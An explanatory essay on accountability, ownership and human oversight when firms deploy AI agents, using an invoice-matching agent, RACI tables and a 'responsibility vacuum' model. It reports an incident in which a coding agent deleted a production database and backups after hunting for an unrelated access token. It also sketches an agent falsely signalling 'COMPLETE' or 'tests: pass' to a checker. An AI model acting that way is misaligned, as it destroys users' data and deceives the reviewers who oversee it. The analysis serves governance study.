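# Accountability and fragmented workflows when people and AI work together

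## Who does what when people and AI share a task

In work that people share with AI systems, accountability is the duty to explain a decision, accept its consequences and correct it. People rarely ask who has this duty when one person does a job with a spreadsheet, but the question matters when the job involves AI agents. These are AI systems that take actions through software, such as sending a payment or changing code, rather than only returning text. A single job may now pass through several companies' software, one or two agents and a handful of employees before anything happens. Some of the context, reasons or ownership can be lost at each handoff. This is usually called workflow fragmentation.

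### An invoice, an agent and a manager

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary mid-sized firm whose finance department runs an agent called Heath Ledger. When an invoice arrives, the agent picks out the vendor's name, the amount and the due date, then matches the invoice to a purchase order, the firm's record of what it agreed to buy. It drafts a short memo that flags anything odd (a missing order number, a price that doesn't match, an unusual quantity) and recommends that the firm approve, reject or hold the payment. It does some small tasks alone, like sending the file to the right budget owner or scheduling the invoice for the next payment run, but it cannot release the money without a human manager's sign-off.

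That version leaves out the suppliers and the IT department. With them back in, the chain looks roughly like this:

| Party | Part in the payment | What can go missing at the next handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the general-purpose language model | Context: which kinds of document the model tends to misread |
| Software vendor | Builds the invoice product and sets its default matching rules | Ownership: who answers for an error that starts in the model |
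| IT department | Connects the agent to the firm's systems and sets its permissions | Context: which records the agent cannot see |
| Finance team | Enters orders, writes the agent's instructions, handles exceptions | Context: things the staff know but never typed in |
| The agent | Reads, matches, recommends | Context: the evidence behind a tidy memo |
| Approving manager | Signs off | Ownership: whether the signature means "I checked this" or "I saw no warning" |

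Suppose a supplier bills the firm for forty laptops, the number on the purchase order, but only thirty arrived. Somebody in the warehouse mentioned this in an email to a colleague in finance, who forgot about it. IT never connected the agent to the delivery records, so the agent compares the invoice with the order, finds that they agree and recommends payment. The manager sees no problems in the memo and approves it, and the firm pays for ten laptops it doesn't have.

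### Four meanings of "responsible"

Ask who was responsible for the laptops and the answer depends on which of four things the question is about.

Causal contribution is the loosest of them. In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) gives the standard test: a person is a cause of an outcome if it would not have happened but for something that person did or failed to do. Nearly everybody in the laptop story meets this test, including the forgetful colleague, the IT staff, the manager and the vendor whose product treats a match between order and invoice as good enough. But Thompson also points out that being *a* cause is far from being *the* cause. Singling out one person requires a further judgement about what others could expect of someone in that position.

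Authority is the recognised power to make, change or stop a decision, and the manager had it over this payment. Wiles and colleagues borrow a distinction from economics between formal authority (the right to approve) and real authority (the effective control that comes from having the initiative and the information). The manager keeps formal authority over every invoice, but if in practice the manager approves whatever the memo recommends, much of the real authority has moved to the agent and to whoever configured it.

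Accountability is a relation between people. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) takes this from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes an actor with an obligation to explain itself to a "forum", meaning somebody who can ask questions, pass judgement and possibly impose a penalty. Any working arrangement therefore has to settle who answers, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. The person who answers need not have caused the harm. An organisation may pick someone for their rank or their ability to give an explanation, so the firm could reasonably make its head of accounts payable, who never saw the invoice, answer to the finance director for the laptops. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) puts as much weight on who must explain the error and revise the decision as on who is to blame.

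The agent cannot fill this role, even if the org chart says it does. A firm can reconfigure the agent or switch it off, but the usual ways of holding an employee accountable don't work on software. One manager told Wiles and colleagues, "It's not like we're going to penalize the AI."

Legal liability concerns who has to compensate whom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse it with responsibility in general. The two differ in the laptop case, where the supplier would ordinarily have to refund the money for goods it never delivered, even though it took no part in the decision to pay. If the supplier has gone bankrupt, the firm probably bears the loss, since the software vendor's licence terms may well rule out a claim.

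One routine mistake has about five causes. One person has authority over it, a different person could be accountable for it, and an outside company is liable.

### Three levels of human involvement

"A human in the loop" properly means that a person must approve an AI output before it takes effect, but people often use the phrase as if it fully described the person's role. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts the ways of involving a person by how their contribution affects the outcome. Suppose a manager oversees an AI system that makes payments. A simple way to apply the paper's idea is to ask what happens when the manager goes on holiday and nobody covers. If payments stop, the manager was a gate. If they continue, the manager was at most a switch, someone who could redirect the process but wasn't needed for it to run.

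When a manager must approve each item, that approval is a gate. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate however routine it has become, so the label describes the manager's position in the process and doesn't imply that the manager reads anything.

At the next level down, the agent pays by default, while the manager supervises a queue and can stop a payment before it goes out. An influential scale of automation places "the computer acts if the human approves" only one step from "the computer gives the human a limited time to veto". Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between the two, and they seem right, because if the manager does nothing, the payment is blocked under an approval rule but goes out under a veto rule.

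The weakest level is reviewing the agent's actions after they take effect. An auditor who goes through last month's payments can change how the agent treats future invoices, but the laptop money has already been paid. A manager who checks a whole week's invoices together before Friday's payment run has more control, despite the delay, because they can still stop any of them.

Real deployments mix the levels. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, lists arrangements ranging from a person approving every action, through approval only for payments above a set amount, to an agent that works without approval and is audited later. Heath Ledger needs a signature to release money but not to route files or schedule invoices, so there is a human in the loop at only one of these steps.

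The main reason not to require human approval at every step is the volume of work. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she approves each reply, she loses the time the agent was supposed to save. If she only reviews the general pattern occasionally, her checks are too coarse to catch what matters to her, such as a breach of confidence in one message. IMDA also concedes that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale.

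### What "without clear governance" means

Governing an invoice agent means writing down who owns it, who can make which decisions, how to escalate problems and what to record.

In the laptop example, without a stated owner, finance assumes that IT owns the agent because IT installed it, while IT assumes that finance does because finance uses it. Without decision rights, nobody knows who may change the matching rule or whether the manager may hold a payment that the agent has recommended. Without an escalation route, the warehouse worker who counts thirty boxes can only report the count by emailing a colleague. Without a record, nobody can show six months later what information the agent had or why the manager approved the payment.

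*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a synthesis of research from several fields, uses the term "authority confusion" for what happens when a system's design makes it unclear who decides. It adds that in systems with several agents, one agent's output often becomes another's input, so a mistake can grow as it passes between them and becomes harder to attribute to anyone. If a second agent had paid invoices based on Heath Ledger's memo, it would have had no sign that the delivery record was missing.

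### Where the ideas come from

The oldest part of the accountability problem arises even without computers. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He thought the two usual responses, assigning responsibility by hierarchy or to the whole group, distorted the idea of responsibility, and he wanted to keep holding individuals responsible.

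In his later essay, Thompson argues against the excuse that if I hadn't done it, someone else would have. Because everyone can use this excuse, accepting it would leave nobody responsible for anything. If it clears the manager who approved the laptops, it also clears the deputy who would have approved them instead. Thompson concedes that the damage an organisation does can exceed the sum of its members' faults. He proposes appointing particular people in advance to watch over the organisation's structure and fix it, so that others know whom to blame if those people fail to.

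In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended this concern to software, naming four barriers to accountability. They are the problem of many hands, the habit of treating bugs as unavoidable, the habit of blaming the computer, and the industry's practice of owning software while disclaiming liability for it. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, later revisited these barriers for machine learning.

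*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) made the more radical claim that a machine that learns while it runs can cause harm for which no person seems fairly answerable, because no one controlled or could foresee what it did. Matthias argued that responsibility requires control, and that an ordinary machine's operating manual establishes who has that control. If the machine behaves as the manual specifies, the operator is responsible for the results. Otherwise, the manufacturer is. One of his examples of a machine that doesn't fit this arrangement is a lift system that adapts to a building's traffic and one day leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and no operator chose it. Matthias rejected having an expert check the output of a cancer-diagnosis system as a solution, because such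 systems exist for places where no expert is available.

Philosophers still dispute whether such gaps exist, and *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* treats the question as open. Baum and colleagues recently replied by defending what they call strict moral answerability. They argue that a person who sets an agent to work owes others an explanation for what it does, even if she did nothing wrong, because she had the chance to take precautions beforehand. This does not show that anyone deserves blame, and Matthias could fairly say that he was asking about more than explanations. Still, the gap looks small for an invoice agent, because people at the firm chose the agent and the records it could see, and could have set a payment limit.

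*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes nearly the reverse problem, in which the wrong person takes the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who protects an automated system by absorbing the blame for it, even though they barely controlled it. Elish's main case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. But the control room had no direct reading of the water level in a key tank, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and kept the plant running. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed it mainly to human error.

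Elish finds the same pattern in how the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, were treated, and expects more of it with self-driving cars. It may also occur in offices. According to *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), simply pairing an employee with AI in work such as lending or hiring can lead others to hold that employee mainly responsible. The manager who signed for the laptops, working from a memo with no delivery data, could easily be held responsible in this way.

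### Three views, four questions

Current views on who should answer for this kind of work fall into roughly three camps. The first holds that the organisation should name one person to answer for each AI system. "Every agent is owned by a person," as Emma Wiles put it in HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. The second holds that a name or signature is worth little unless that person has the time, information and power to check the work. Romanchuk and Bondar's *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) is named for cases in which nobody had both authority over a decision and the capacity to understand it. The third would make the organisation as a whole answer for the work by setting limits, monitoring and repairing harm, without a person approving every item.

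A firm could borrow from all three, and many probably will. They come apart on four questions:

1. Does AI really break the work into pieces that nobody oversees, or does it mostly move effort from the people who produce the work to the people who review it? If the work has mostly moved, more time for reviewers might fix a lot.
2. Do people check AI work well enough to answer for it? A signature rule depends on this, and there is reason for doubt, since in an experiment by Wiles and colleagues some managers caught fewer errors when they believed an "AI employee" had written the documents.
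3. After something goes wrong, can anyone trace who decided what? A named owner who cannot reconstruct the decision has little to explain, and an organisation in the same position cannot learn much from it either.
4. Whom do laws, standards and regulators hold responsible at present: the individual who signed, the company that deployed the system, or the developer that built it?

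## The case for one named person answering for each AI system

A firm can't discipline an AI agent as it would an employee. Trent (2026) points out in *Don't Blame the Bot* that an agent also can't explain itself to a regulator or absorb the cost of its mistake. Burke (2026), in *Agency and Accountability in the Age of Agentic AI*, quotes a 1979 IBM training manual which stated that "a computer can never be held accountable" and concluded that computers must never make management decisions. Firms have since abandoned that rule and let agents make small management decisions all day, but people who want a named owner still accept the premise behind it. They argue that if software is going to make decisions anyway, a particular person has to answer for them, and the firm should pick that person before anything goes wrong.

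It matters that the person is named in advance, because responsibility can be hard to settle after something goes wrong. Treescape Technologies' *When AI starts making decisions, who is accountable?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that refunds a customer and closes the case within seconds. Finance later discovers that the refund window had passed and the customer never sent the item back. Blame could fall on whoever configured the agent, on the integration team that gave it access to payments, or on the manager who agreed to use it. Each could have a decent defence, since the configurer copied the returns policy as written, the integration team only supplied access, and the manager relied on both of them. These defences can all be true at once, which leaves the firm with a loss and nobody whose job it is to change the agent.

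With ordinary software, the firm could at least inspect the code. Trent explains that programmers used to give a program both a goal and a method, whereas people often give an agent only the goal ("Resolve this ticket"). When the agent does something strange, the step that caused the trouble may have no human author. With a named owner, the firm can get an explanation and a repair without first having to find an author.

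A well-known accident from April 2026 involved even more parties. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes how Jeremy Crane, founder of the car rental platform PocketOS, gave a routine task to a coding agent made by Cursor and powered by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a place for testing changes, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, and searched an unrelated file for the access token it needed. The deletion erased the production database and its backups, and Crane was still restoring service thirty hours later.

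The main fault could plausibly lie with the user, the agent's maker, the model's developer or the host, but PocketOS's customers knew whom to call without settling that question. In a company that small, the founder, Crane, is responsible by default, but in a firm with five thousand employees nobody has that role until somebody is appointed to it. Having a clear owner doesn't by itself prevent failures, since PocketOS had about as clear an owner as a company can have and still lost its database.

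Perhaps the best argument for naming someone early is that it warns them they may be blamed. *When Agent Accountability Lands on Managers* (2026) reports four experiments, with 1,801 participants, in which people tended to blame the human working alongside an AI whether or not the firm had named an owner. A manager who is likely to be blamed either way is better off knowing beforehand, while there is still time to ask for more authority or turn the job down.

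A company's name is enough to show the public who should answer for a failure, but staff also need to know who will fix it. Quiggin (2026), in *We don't need to panic about AI*, recalls that "the computer made a mistake" was a routine excuse in the 1960s, and contrasts it with recent outages at the Australian phone companies Telstra and Optus, for which everybody blamed the companies rather than the computers. Inside Optus, though, somebody still had to tell a particular person to fix the fault.

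### The MIT Sloan and BCG panel

In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) asked their international panel of AI experts whether they agreed that "responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), 72% of the 29 experts who responded agreed (55%) or strongly agreed (17%), 17% disagreed or strongly disagreed, and 10% were neutral.

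An expert could agree with the whole statement and still want the company, rather than one named person, to answer for an AI system, and some of the comments lean that way. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, stressed that people build agents, companies deploy them and someone profits from them. The majority shared a dislike of talking about agents as if they carried moral or legal weight. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore described the result of such talk as "The model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged," and warned that it helps firms and governments to launder responsibility.

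Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed that governance "will fail" if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers, arguing that failure is not inevitable. He has a point about the strength of that prediction, since a firm that expects its agents to act on their own initiative might set tighter permissions than one that thinks of them as tools. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management said firms should not treat agents as autonomous decision makers when the stakes are high, but that doing so may be fine elsewhere. Walsh's distinction is more useful for deciding ownership, because an agent that forwards files to budget owners needs much less attention than one that recommends payments.

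In the article that reported the vote, Elizabeth Renieris, David Kiron, Steven Mills and Anne Kleppe also made the recommendation "Name a human accountable for every decision," arguing that regulators, courts and boards need someone to hold responsible. Their next recommendation, "Govern the system, not the agent," extends responsibility to the developers who built the system, the enterprise that deploys it and the people who decided what it would be used for.

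SmarterArticles calls both recommendations sensible but notes that they are in tension. A firm can name an owner in an afternoon, while getting a developer, a vendor and three departments to accept their shares of responsibility takes months of negotiation. A court or a newspaper will look for the named person first anyway, so there is a real danger that firms will name someone and stop there. Amit Shah, a panellist who runs Instalily.ai, called the phrase "autonomous decision maker" a route to "blame laundering with better vocabulary". SmarterArticles argues that naming a lone owner can also launder blame, by moving it from the company to the nearest employee.

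The conflict shrinks if naming someone means giving that person the duty to explain and correct, without making them the sole cause or the one who pays. In the laptop case, the head of accounts payable could answer for the payment by reporting that IT never connected the delivery records and that the vendor's default rule was too lax. IT and the vendor would then have to fix those problems. This only works if the head of accounts payable can get answers from both. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* goes further, arguing that the search for a single culprit is failing and that firms should distribute ownership across teams. But an owner in this sense needn't be a culprit, and a team that shares ownership still has to decide who responds when something goes wrong.

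Naming a person to answer for every decision is also much more demanding than naming one for every system. An invoice agent makes thousands of small decisions a month. If the firm names the same person for all of them, that person is in effect the system's owner. If it names someone to consider each one individually, it is back to approving every item by hand. The workable interpretation is probably one owner per agent, plus a named approver for decisions above some threshold.

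### From a list of agents to a list of owners

A firm can't assign an owner to an agent it doesn't know it has, so it first needs an inventory. A useful entry would record what the agent is for, which vendor and model it depends on, which records it can read, what it can do without approval, who owns it and when someone last checked these details.

Keeping the list accurate is harder than writing it. Bhatiya and Movasseghi report a suggestion from a panel discussion that agents should have their own identities in a firm's access system, instead of using an employee's login or a generic service account. Suppose the invoice agent logs in as a clerk named Priya. The records will show that Priya opened four hundred invoices at three in the morning, and anyone investigating will suspect her first. If the agent has its own identity, the firm can trace its actions and can also refuse access to any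 identity that has no owner on the list.

The owner should be a person. Pluralsight's *AI accountability*, a post from a training company, objects to entries such as "engineering owns it" because agents change after launch. Engineers may have built the first version six months ago, and since then the business process may have changed several times and the agent may have gained data sources, tools and autonomy. The entry still looks fine, but it describes an earlier version of the agent. A sensible rule would therefore require the owner to reconfirm the entry whenever the agent gets a new permission or the owner changes jobs.

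Enterprise AI World's *Governing the Agents Before They Govern Us* adds that the owner must answer for the agent's behavior as well as its benefits. The natural candidate is often the executive who sponsored the project, but that executive has promised savings and so has a strong reason to keep the agent running.

Overseeing most agents takes two kinds of knowledge, so firms may name two people. A business owner understands the process and approves the agent's purpose, limits and acceptable risks, as Treescape Technologies recommends. A technical owner looks after its permissions, logs and updates. McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* similarly separates "end-user" accountability, for the workflow's output, from "platform" accountability, for building, training and tuning the agent. In its example, an online retailer uses an AI tool to run email campaigns. The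 marketing managers set the objectives, approve the content and answer for the emails. A marketing operations specialist answers for the tuning, such as adjusting the targeting for the season, and would judge when an agent is ready to move from "intern" to "supervisor". McKinsey also mentions a possible third role, usually in central IT, managing which agents the firm builds or buys.

McKinsey expects this split only where people lead the work and the AI assists them. Where the agent leads, with or without a human in the loop, it expects the two kinds of accountability to merge. Heath Ledger is an agent-led case, since it does nearly everything up to the signature. McKinsey gives no reason for the merger, but it makes sense because an agent's tuning determines more of the result as the agent does more of the work. It makes little sense for one person to answer for payments while somebody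 else controls the matching rule.

Few heads of accounts payable can tune an agent, so a firm could keep both a business owner and a technical owner. The technical owner would take instructions from the business owner about this one agent and work for IT in every other respect.

Both owners need an escalation route, a written path for problems that the person who finds them can't solve. For the invoice agent, a warehouse worker who counts a short delivery might tell an accounts clerk the same day. The clerk would put a hold on the invoice and tell the business owner before the next payment run. If finance and purchasing disagreed, the finance director would decide. The most important part of the route is what happens when somebody doesn't reply, and for payments the safe default is to keep holding the money.

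### A RACI table for the invoice agent

Firms often record decision rights in a RACI table, which lists who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task. Whoever does the work is "responsible". The accountable person answers for the result, and by convention each task has exactly one accountable person. People who are consulted give advice beforehand, and people who are informed hear about the task afterwards.

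Here is a version for Heath Ledger, with the head of accounts payable as business owner and a systems analyst in IT as technical owner.

| Task or decision | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice to its order and draft the memo | Heath Ledger | Head of accounts payable | Nobody | Approving manager |
| Approve, reject or hold a payment | Approving manager | Head of accounts payable | Budget owner | Accounts clerk |
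| Resolve a mismatch that the agent flags | Accounts clerk | Head of accounts payable | Purchasing, warehouse | Approving manager |
| Change the matching rule or the agent's access | Systems analyst | Head of accounts payable | Vendor, internal audit | Approving managers |
| Stop the agent in an emergency | Any approving manager or the systems analyst | Head of accounts payable | Nobody | Finance director, vendor |
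| Decide each year whether to keep the agent | Head of accounts payable | Finance director | IT, internal audit | Finance staff |

The agent can appear in the "responsible" column because it does some of the work, but it never appears under "accountable". The finance director is accountable for the last row so that the owner doesn't have the final word on their own project. Some firms would make the approving manager accountable for each payment, which is defensible if the manager can see more than the agent's memo.

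Now suppose the firm orders sixty office chairs at $120 each. A buyer in purchasing later negotiates the price down to $105 by phone but forgets to change the order. The supplier also forgets and bills at $120. Heath Ledger compares the invoice with the order and finds that they match. This time the approving manager personally checks the price against the order too, but it matches again, and the firm overpays by $900.

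Everybody followed the table. The row for mismatches didn't apply because the agent had nothing to flag, and no row covers keeping the purchase orders up to date. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart: Who Holds the Hot Potato?*, Heil (2026) points out more generally that a reviewer who confirms that an answer matches its source hasn't established whether the source is still true, or whether anyone is accountable for keeping it true.

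The firm can add a row and make the head of purchasing accountable for the orders. It will then probably find that nobody is accountable for the credit notes. The agent's owner would also depend on records in a department where they have no authority.

Deloitte considers RACI a possible first step for AI, but objects that it relies on authority staying where the table put it. Deloitte would therefore add override privileges, escalation paths and consensus rules built into the system. An override would have helped with the chairs if the buyer could have frozen the order in two clicks while still on the phone. A catch-all row in the table would help with other surprises by sending anything not listed to the head of accounts payable and holding the payment. That row wouldn't have saved the $900, because nobody noticed anything to report.

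### How many organisations do this

There is far more survey data on how many firms use agents than on how many have given them owners. The closest to an independent source is the research programme that MIT Sloan Management Review runs with BCG, although BCG sells advice on the subject. *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, 2025) drew on a global survey of 2,102 respondents from spring 2025. BCG (2025), citing survey work with the same journal, reported that only 10% of companies let agents make decisions and that this would rise to 35% within three years.

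Later figures are much higher. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) covers a survey of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries, which the software company SAS commissioned. Nearly 90% said that agents play some decision-making role in their organisations, though only 66% said they trusted agentic AI. Adoption has grown quickly, but the survey's wording probably also explains much of the increase, since an agent that only recommends which invoices to pay has "some role" in the decision.

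None of these figures counts named owners. More relevant is research by IBM, which also sells AI. In *UK businesses are more excited about AI than ever before*, Moore (2026) reports that many British firms are split on where responsibility for AI lies. Anandarajan (2026), a professor at Drexel University, draws on a survey in which many companies saw early benefits from agents. He describes organisations adding manual checks and approval steps as their systems grow, and argues that stepping in late can limit the damage from a decision but rarely clarifies who is accountable for it. This is consistent with firms deploying AI first and looking for an owner afterwards, but it doesn't show what share of them find one.

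Even if a survey asked firms whether they have clear ownership of their AI agents, the answers would be weak evidence, because it is easy to say yes. A better test would be to pick ten agents from a firm's inventory, call the person listed as each one's owner, and ask what the agent can do and how to stop it.

### What an owner would need

The obvious objection is that the owner may not control the agent. SmarterArticles describes the likely victim as an employee who approved a system that other people designed, and who could neither inspect all of it nor do much to stop it. Naming an owner is therefore not enough, and can formalize what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over. *Responsibility Before Automation* argues that a person doesn't provide meaningful oversight merely because a workflow stops at their screen. It cites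 the EU's AI Act, which calls for people overseeing high-risk systems to have competence, training, authority and support.

The named-owner view survives the objection if the powers come with the appointment. For Heath Ledger, the head of accounts payable would need to be able to:

- stop the agent at once, without asking IT or the project's sponsor;
- set the amount above which a payment needs a second look;
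- refuse a new data source, tool or model version;
- see the agent's logs and the records behind any memo;
- get answers from IT, purchasing and the vendor by a deadline, with the vendor's part written into its contract;
- take a dispute to the finance director, and hand the ownership back if the firm withdraws any of these powers.

The owner also needs time and money. If the agent handles 5,000 invoices a month and the owner has someone check 2% of them against the delivery records, at ten minutes each, those 100 checks take about 17 hours, or roughly two working days. Handling incidents and reviewing changes to the agent might take another day. Connecting the agent to the delivery records would cost extra, and IT would need a budget to charge it to. Checking all 5,000 invoices this way would take about 833 hours a month, the full-time work of five people, so the owner of a system shouldn't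 also have to approve every item.

The owner could also use the sample to check whether the managers catch errors before they sign. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* suggests counting how often, over six months, someone documented a decision to go against an AI recommendation. A count of zero might mean that the agent was always right. But if the monthly samples suggest that 1% of recommendations are wrong, then the agent was wrong about roughly 300 of the 30,000 invoices in those six months, and a count of zero means the managers overruled none of those recommendations.

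Some agents have no suitable owner. One that works across purchasing, finance and the warehouse may need an owner senior enough to instruct all three departments, and someone that senior is unlikely to know how the matching rule works. If nobody in the firm has both the authority and a way to get the knowledge, the case for a single owner implies that the firm should reduce what the agent does until somebody can own it, or not run it. Much of the advice to "name an owner" leaves this out, perhaps because it makes the advice less appealing.

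It also limits how many agents one person can own. Accenture and the Wharton School wrote in a joint report, covered by Fortune (2026), that "intelligence may be scalable, but accountability is not." McKinsey imagines a manager with a small human team coordinating hundreds of agents, but if each agent takes three working days a month, a person who did nothing else could own only six or seven.

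## The case that a signature means little without time and power to check

A firm that ignores this limit and gives one manager forty agents will still have a complete list of owners, and an auditor who looks only for missing names won't find any. People who hold the second view worry about such a list because the firm can take it as proof that somebody controls the agents, when no one person could control forty.

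The most developed version of this view comes from software, where agents can produce work faster than people can read it. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, January 2026) considers a common arrangement in which an agent writes a code change, automated checks run on it, and a person approves or rejects it. The checks, known as continuous integration (CI), can confirm that the program still builds and passes its existing tests, but not that the tests are good enough or that the change does what anybody intended.

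### Authority without capacity

Romanchuk and Bondar say a person has authority over a decision if they hold the formal right to trigger it and the organisation recognises them as the one who made it, whether or not they understand it. The decision must also be irreversible or binding on others, as a payment is. A person has capacity if, in the time available, they could work out what went into the decision, what it does and how it might plausibly fail, well enough to answer for it. That takes time, attention and access to the underlying material, so an expert with three minutes, or with only a summary, may have no capacity at all.

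A responsibility vacuum exists for a decision D when D has taken effect and nobody has both:

Vacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) and, for every E, not (Authority(E, D) and Capacity(E, D))

E stands for anyone or anything that might answer for the decision. The condition must hold for every E, so one overworked reviewer doesn't create a vacuum if a colleague has both the right to decide and the time to check.

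Because the definition of capacity says "could", it doesn't excuse people who skip checks they had time for. The manager who paid for forty laptops had authority over the payment. If a two-minute call to the warehouse would have revealed that ten were missing, and the manager had time to make it, then the manager also had capacity, and failing to call was ordinary carelessness. But if there were two hundred invoices to sign that day, two minutes on each would have taken nearly seven hours, and the manager probably couldn't have checked them all.

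### Sixty changes a day

The rest of the argument compares G, the number of decisions that need approval in a given time, with H, the number a person can properly verify in that time.

In an invented example, a reviewer has six hours a day to review changes and needs 30 minutes to understand each one, so they can understand 12 a day. That is enough if the agents produce 10 changes a day, but if the team runs more agents and they produce 60, the reviewer has six minutes for each.

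Romanchuk and Bondar reason as follows:

1. While G is no higher than H, the reviewer can understand every change, so the person with authority also has capacity.
2. As G rises above H, each change gets less time and the checking gets worse.
3. At some multiple of H, which they call τ (the Greek letter tau), the time per change falls below the minimum needed to understand it. From then on the reviewer approves on the strength of signals such as a green tick from CI. They call this "ritual review" and think it sets in as a sudden shift rather than a gradual decline.
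4. A team can raise G almost without limit by running more agents in parallel, while H grows at best in line with the number of reviewers. For any fixed staff, then, some rate of work will push them past the threshold.

They limit the claim to decisions that are irreversible or costly to get wrong, such as releasing software or making a payment.

This can happen even when reviewers are diligent and well trained. Psychologists have long studied automation complacency, the tendency to trust a machine too much, but a conscientious reviewer with six minutes would have the same problem. If the argument is right, training reviewers not to overtrust AI won't fix it.

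It also predicts a frustrating investigation when something breaks. The reviewer points to CI, which shows that the checks passed, but some of those checks may rest on the agent's own report that it had finished. Romanchuk and Bondar sketch a coordinating program that accepts a task as complete when the agent's output contains the word "COMPLETE", no subtasks remain open and the result has stayed the same for two rounds. Another component looks for the text "tests: pass". An agent could write both even if nobody had run a test.

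### More checks, less reading

After a bad release, teams usually add more automated checks. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that this can make things worse for an overloaded reviewer in two ways. First, the reviewer still has only six minutes, and spends them on the ten green ticks because they are much quicker to read than four hundred lines of code. Second, as the team gets used to approving on ticks, reviewers stop routinely reading the code and lose touch with how the program works, so H falls even though staffing and working hours haven't changed.

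The log doesn't show how carefully someone checked the work, because an approval after half an hour of reading leaves the same entry as an approval after a glance.

A good check can also save time. If CI reliably catches a known security flaw, the reviewer no longer has to look for it and might understand a change in 20 minutes instead of 30, which would raise H from 12 to 18. Romanchuk and Bondar accept that better signals can move the threshold, but they don't say when this gain outweighs the harm of reviewers reading less of the code, and they measure neither. The worry that checks reduce reading is plausible, and a team could test it by timing how long reviewers keep the code itself open before and after it adds checks.

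Some evidence also suggests that people check more carefully when they are held accountable. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) cites research in which participants relied less on automation when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. A signature rule may well get people to use the time they have, but it would not give more time to a reviewer who has six minutes for a change that takes 30 to check.

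### How much the model assumes

Nobody has measured τ. Romanchuk and Bondar say their conclusion only requires that τ exists, and mathematically they're right, since for any fixed H there is always a larger G. But a firm wants to know whether it has crossed the line. Suppose our reviewer prefers to spend 30 minutes on each change but can just about understand one in ten minutes. Then τ is 3, the line is at 36 changes a day, and sixty changes is far past it. If five minutes is just about enough, τ is 6, the line is at 72, and sixty is hard but possible. The model doesn't show which of these cases applies to a firm, and the firm would find it difficult to work out, because the paper deliberately leaves "meaningful verification" as an ideal without saying how to measure it.

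The sudden shift is also doubtful because it depends on the reviewer dividing the day evenly among the changes. A sensible reviewer might instead spend 30 minutes on each of the 12 riskiest changes and approve the other 48 without checking them. The vacuum would then cover 48 decisions instead of 60, and perhaps not the worst ones. It is hard to identify the risky changes without reading them, but teams can partly do so by looking at which part of the program each change affects.

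The model also assumes that each change needs its own sign-off, that the organisation rewards speed over depth, and that nobody owns the day's changes as a batch. If somebody did own the batch, the conclusion would no longer follow. Without the pressure for speed, the reviewer would approve twelve changes and leave 48 in the queue. These arrangements are mostly choices that a manager could quickly reverse, although Romanchuk and Bondar call the vacuum a structural property of such systems. They more or less concede that it can be avoided when they list slower output as one remedy, which would give up the speed that the firm bought the agents for. Another remedy would be to hire four more reviewers.

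The paper gives a schematic example but no data from a real team. It makes a good case that a vacuum would appear under certain conditions, but it would take studies of workplaces to show whether people end up answering for things they can't check or change.

### Three jobs for AI, three kinds of help

In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who had used a workplace AI system regularly for at least three months. Six worked in health care, five in finance and five in what the study calls management, a group that included two crew members at a chain. Each participant demonstrated the system during an interview of about an hour and a half at their workplace. The researchers then compared who made the consequential decision in each case, who could contest it, who had to explain it and who suffered if it went wrong, and found AI in three roles.

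| Role of the AI | Who decides | What the worker answers for | Help the worker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant (health care) | The clinician | Their own decision | Warnings about when the output may be unreliable, and the alternatives it considered |
| Arbiter (finance) | The AI system | Explaining the decision to a customer | Reasons and next steps to pass on, and a way to register exceptions |
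| Manager (scheduling, hiring, allocation) | The AI system sets the default | Following it, or justifying a departure | A view of the rules and patterns, and ways to challenge them |

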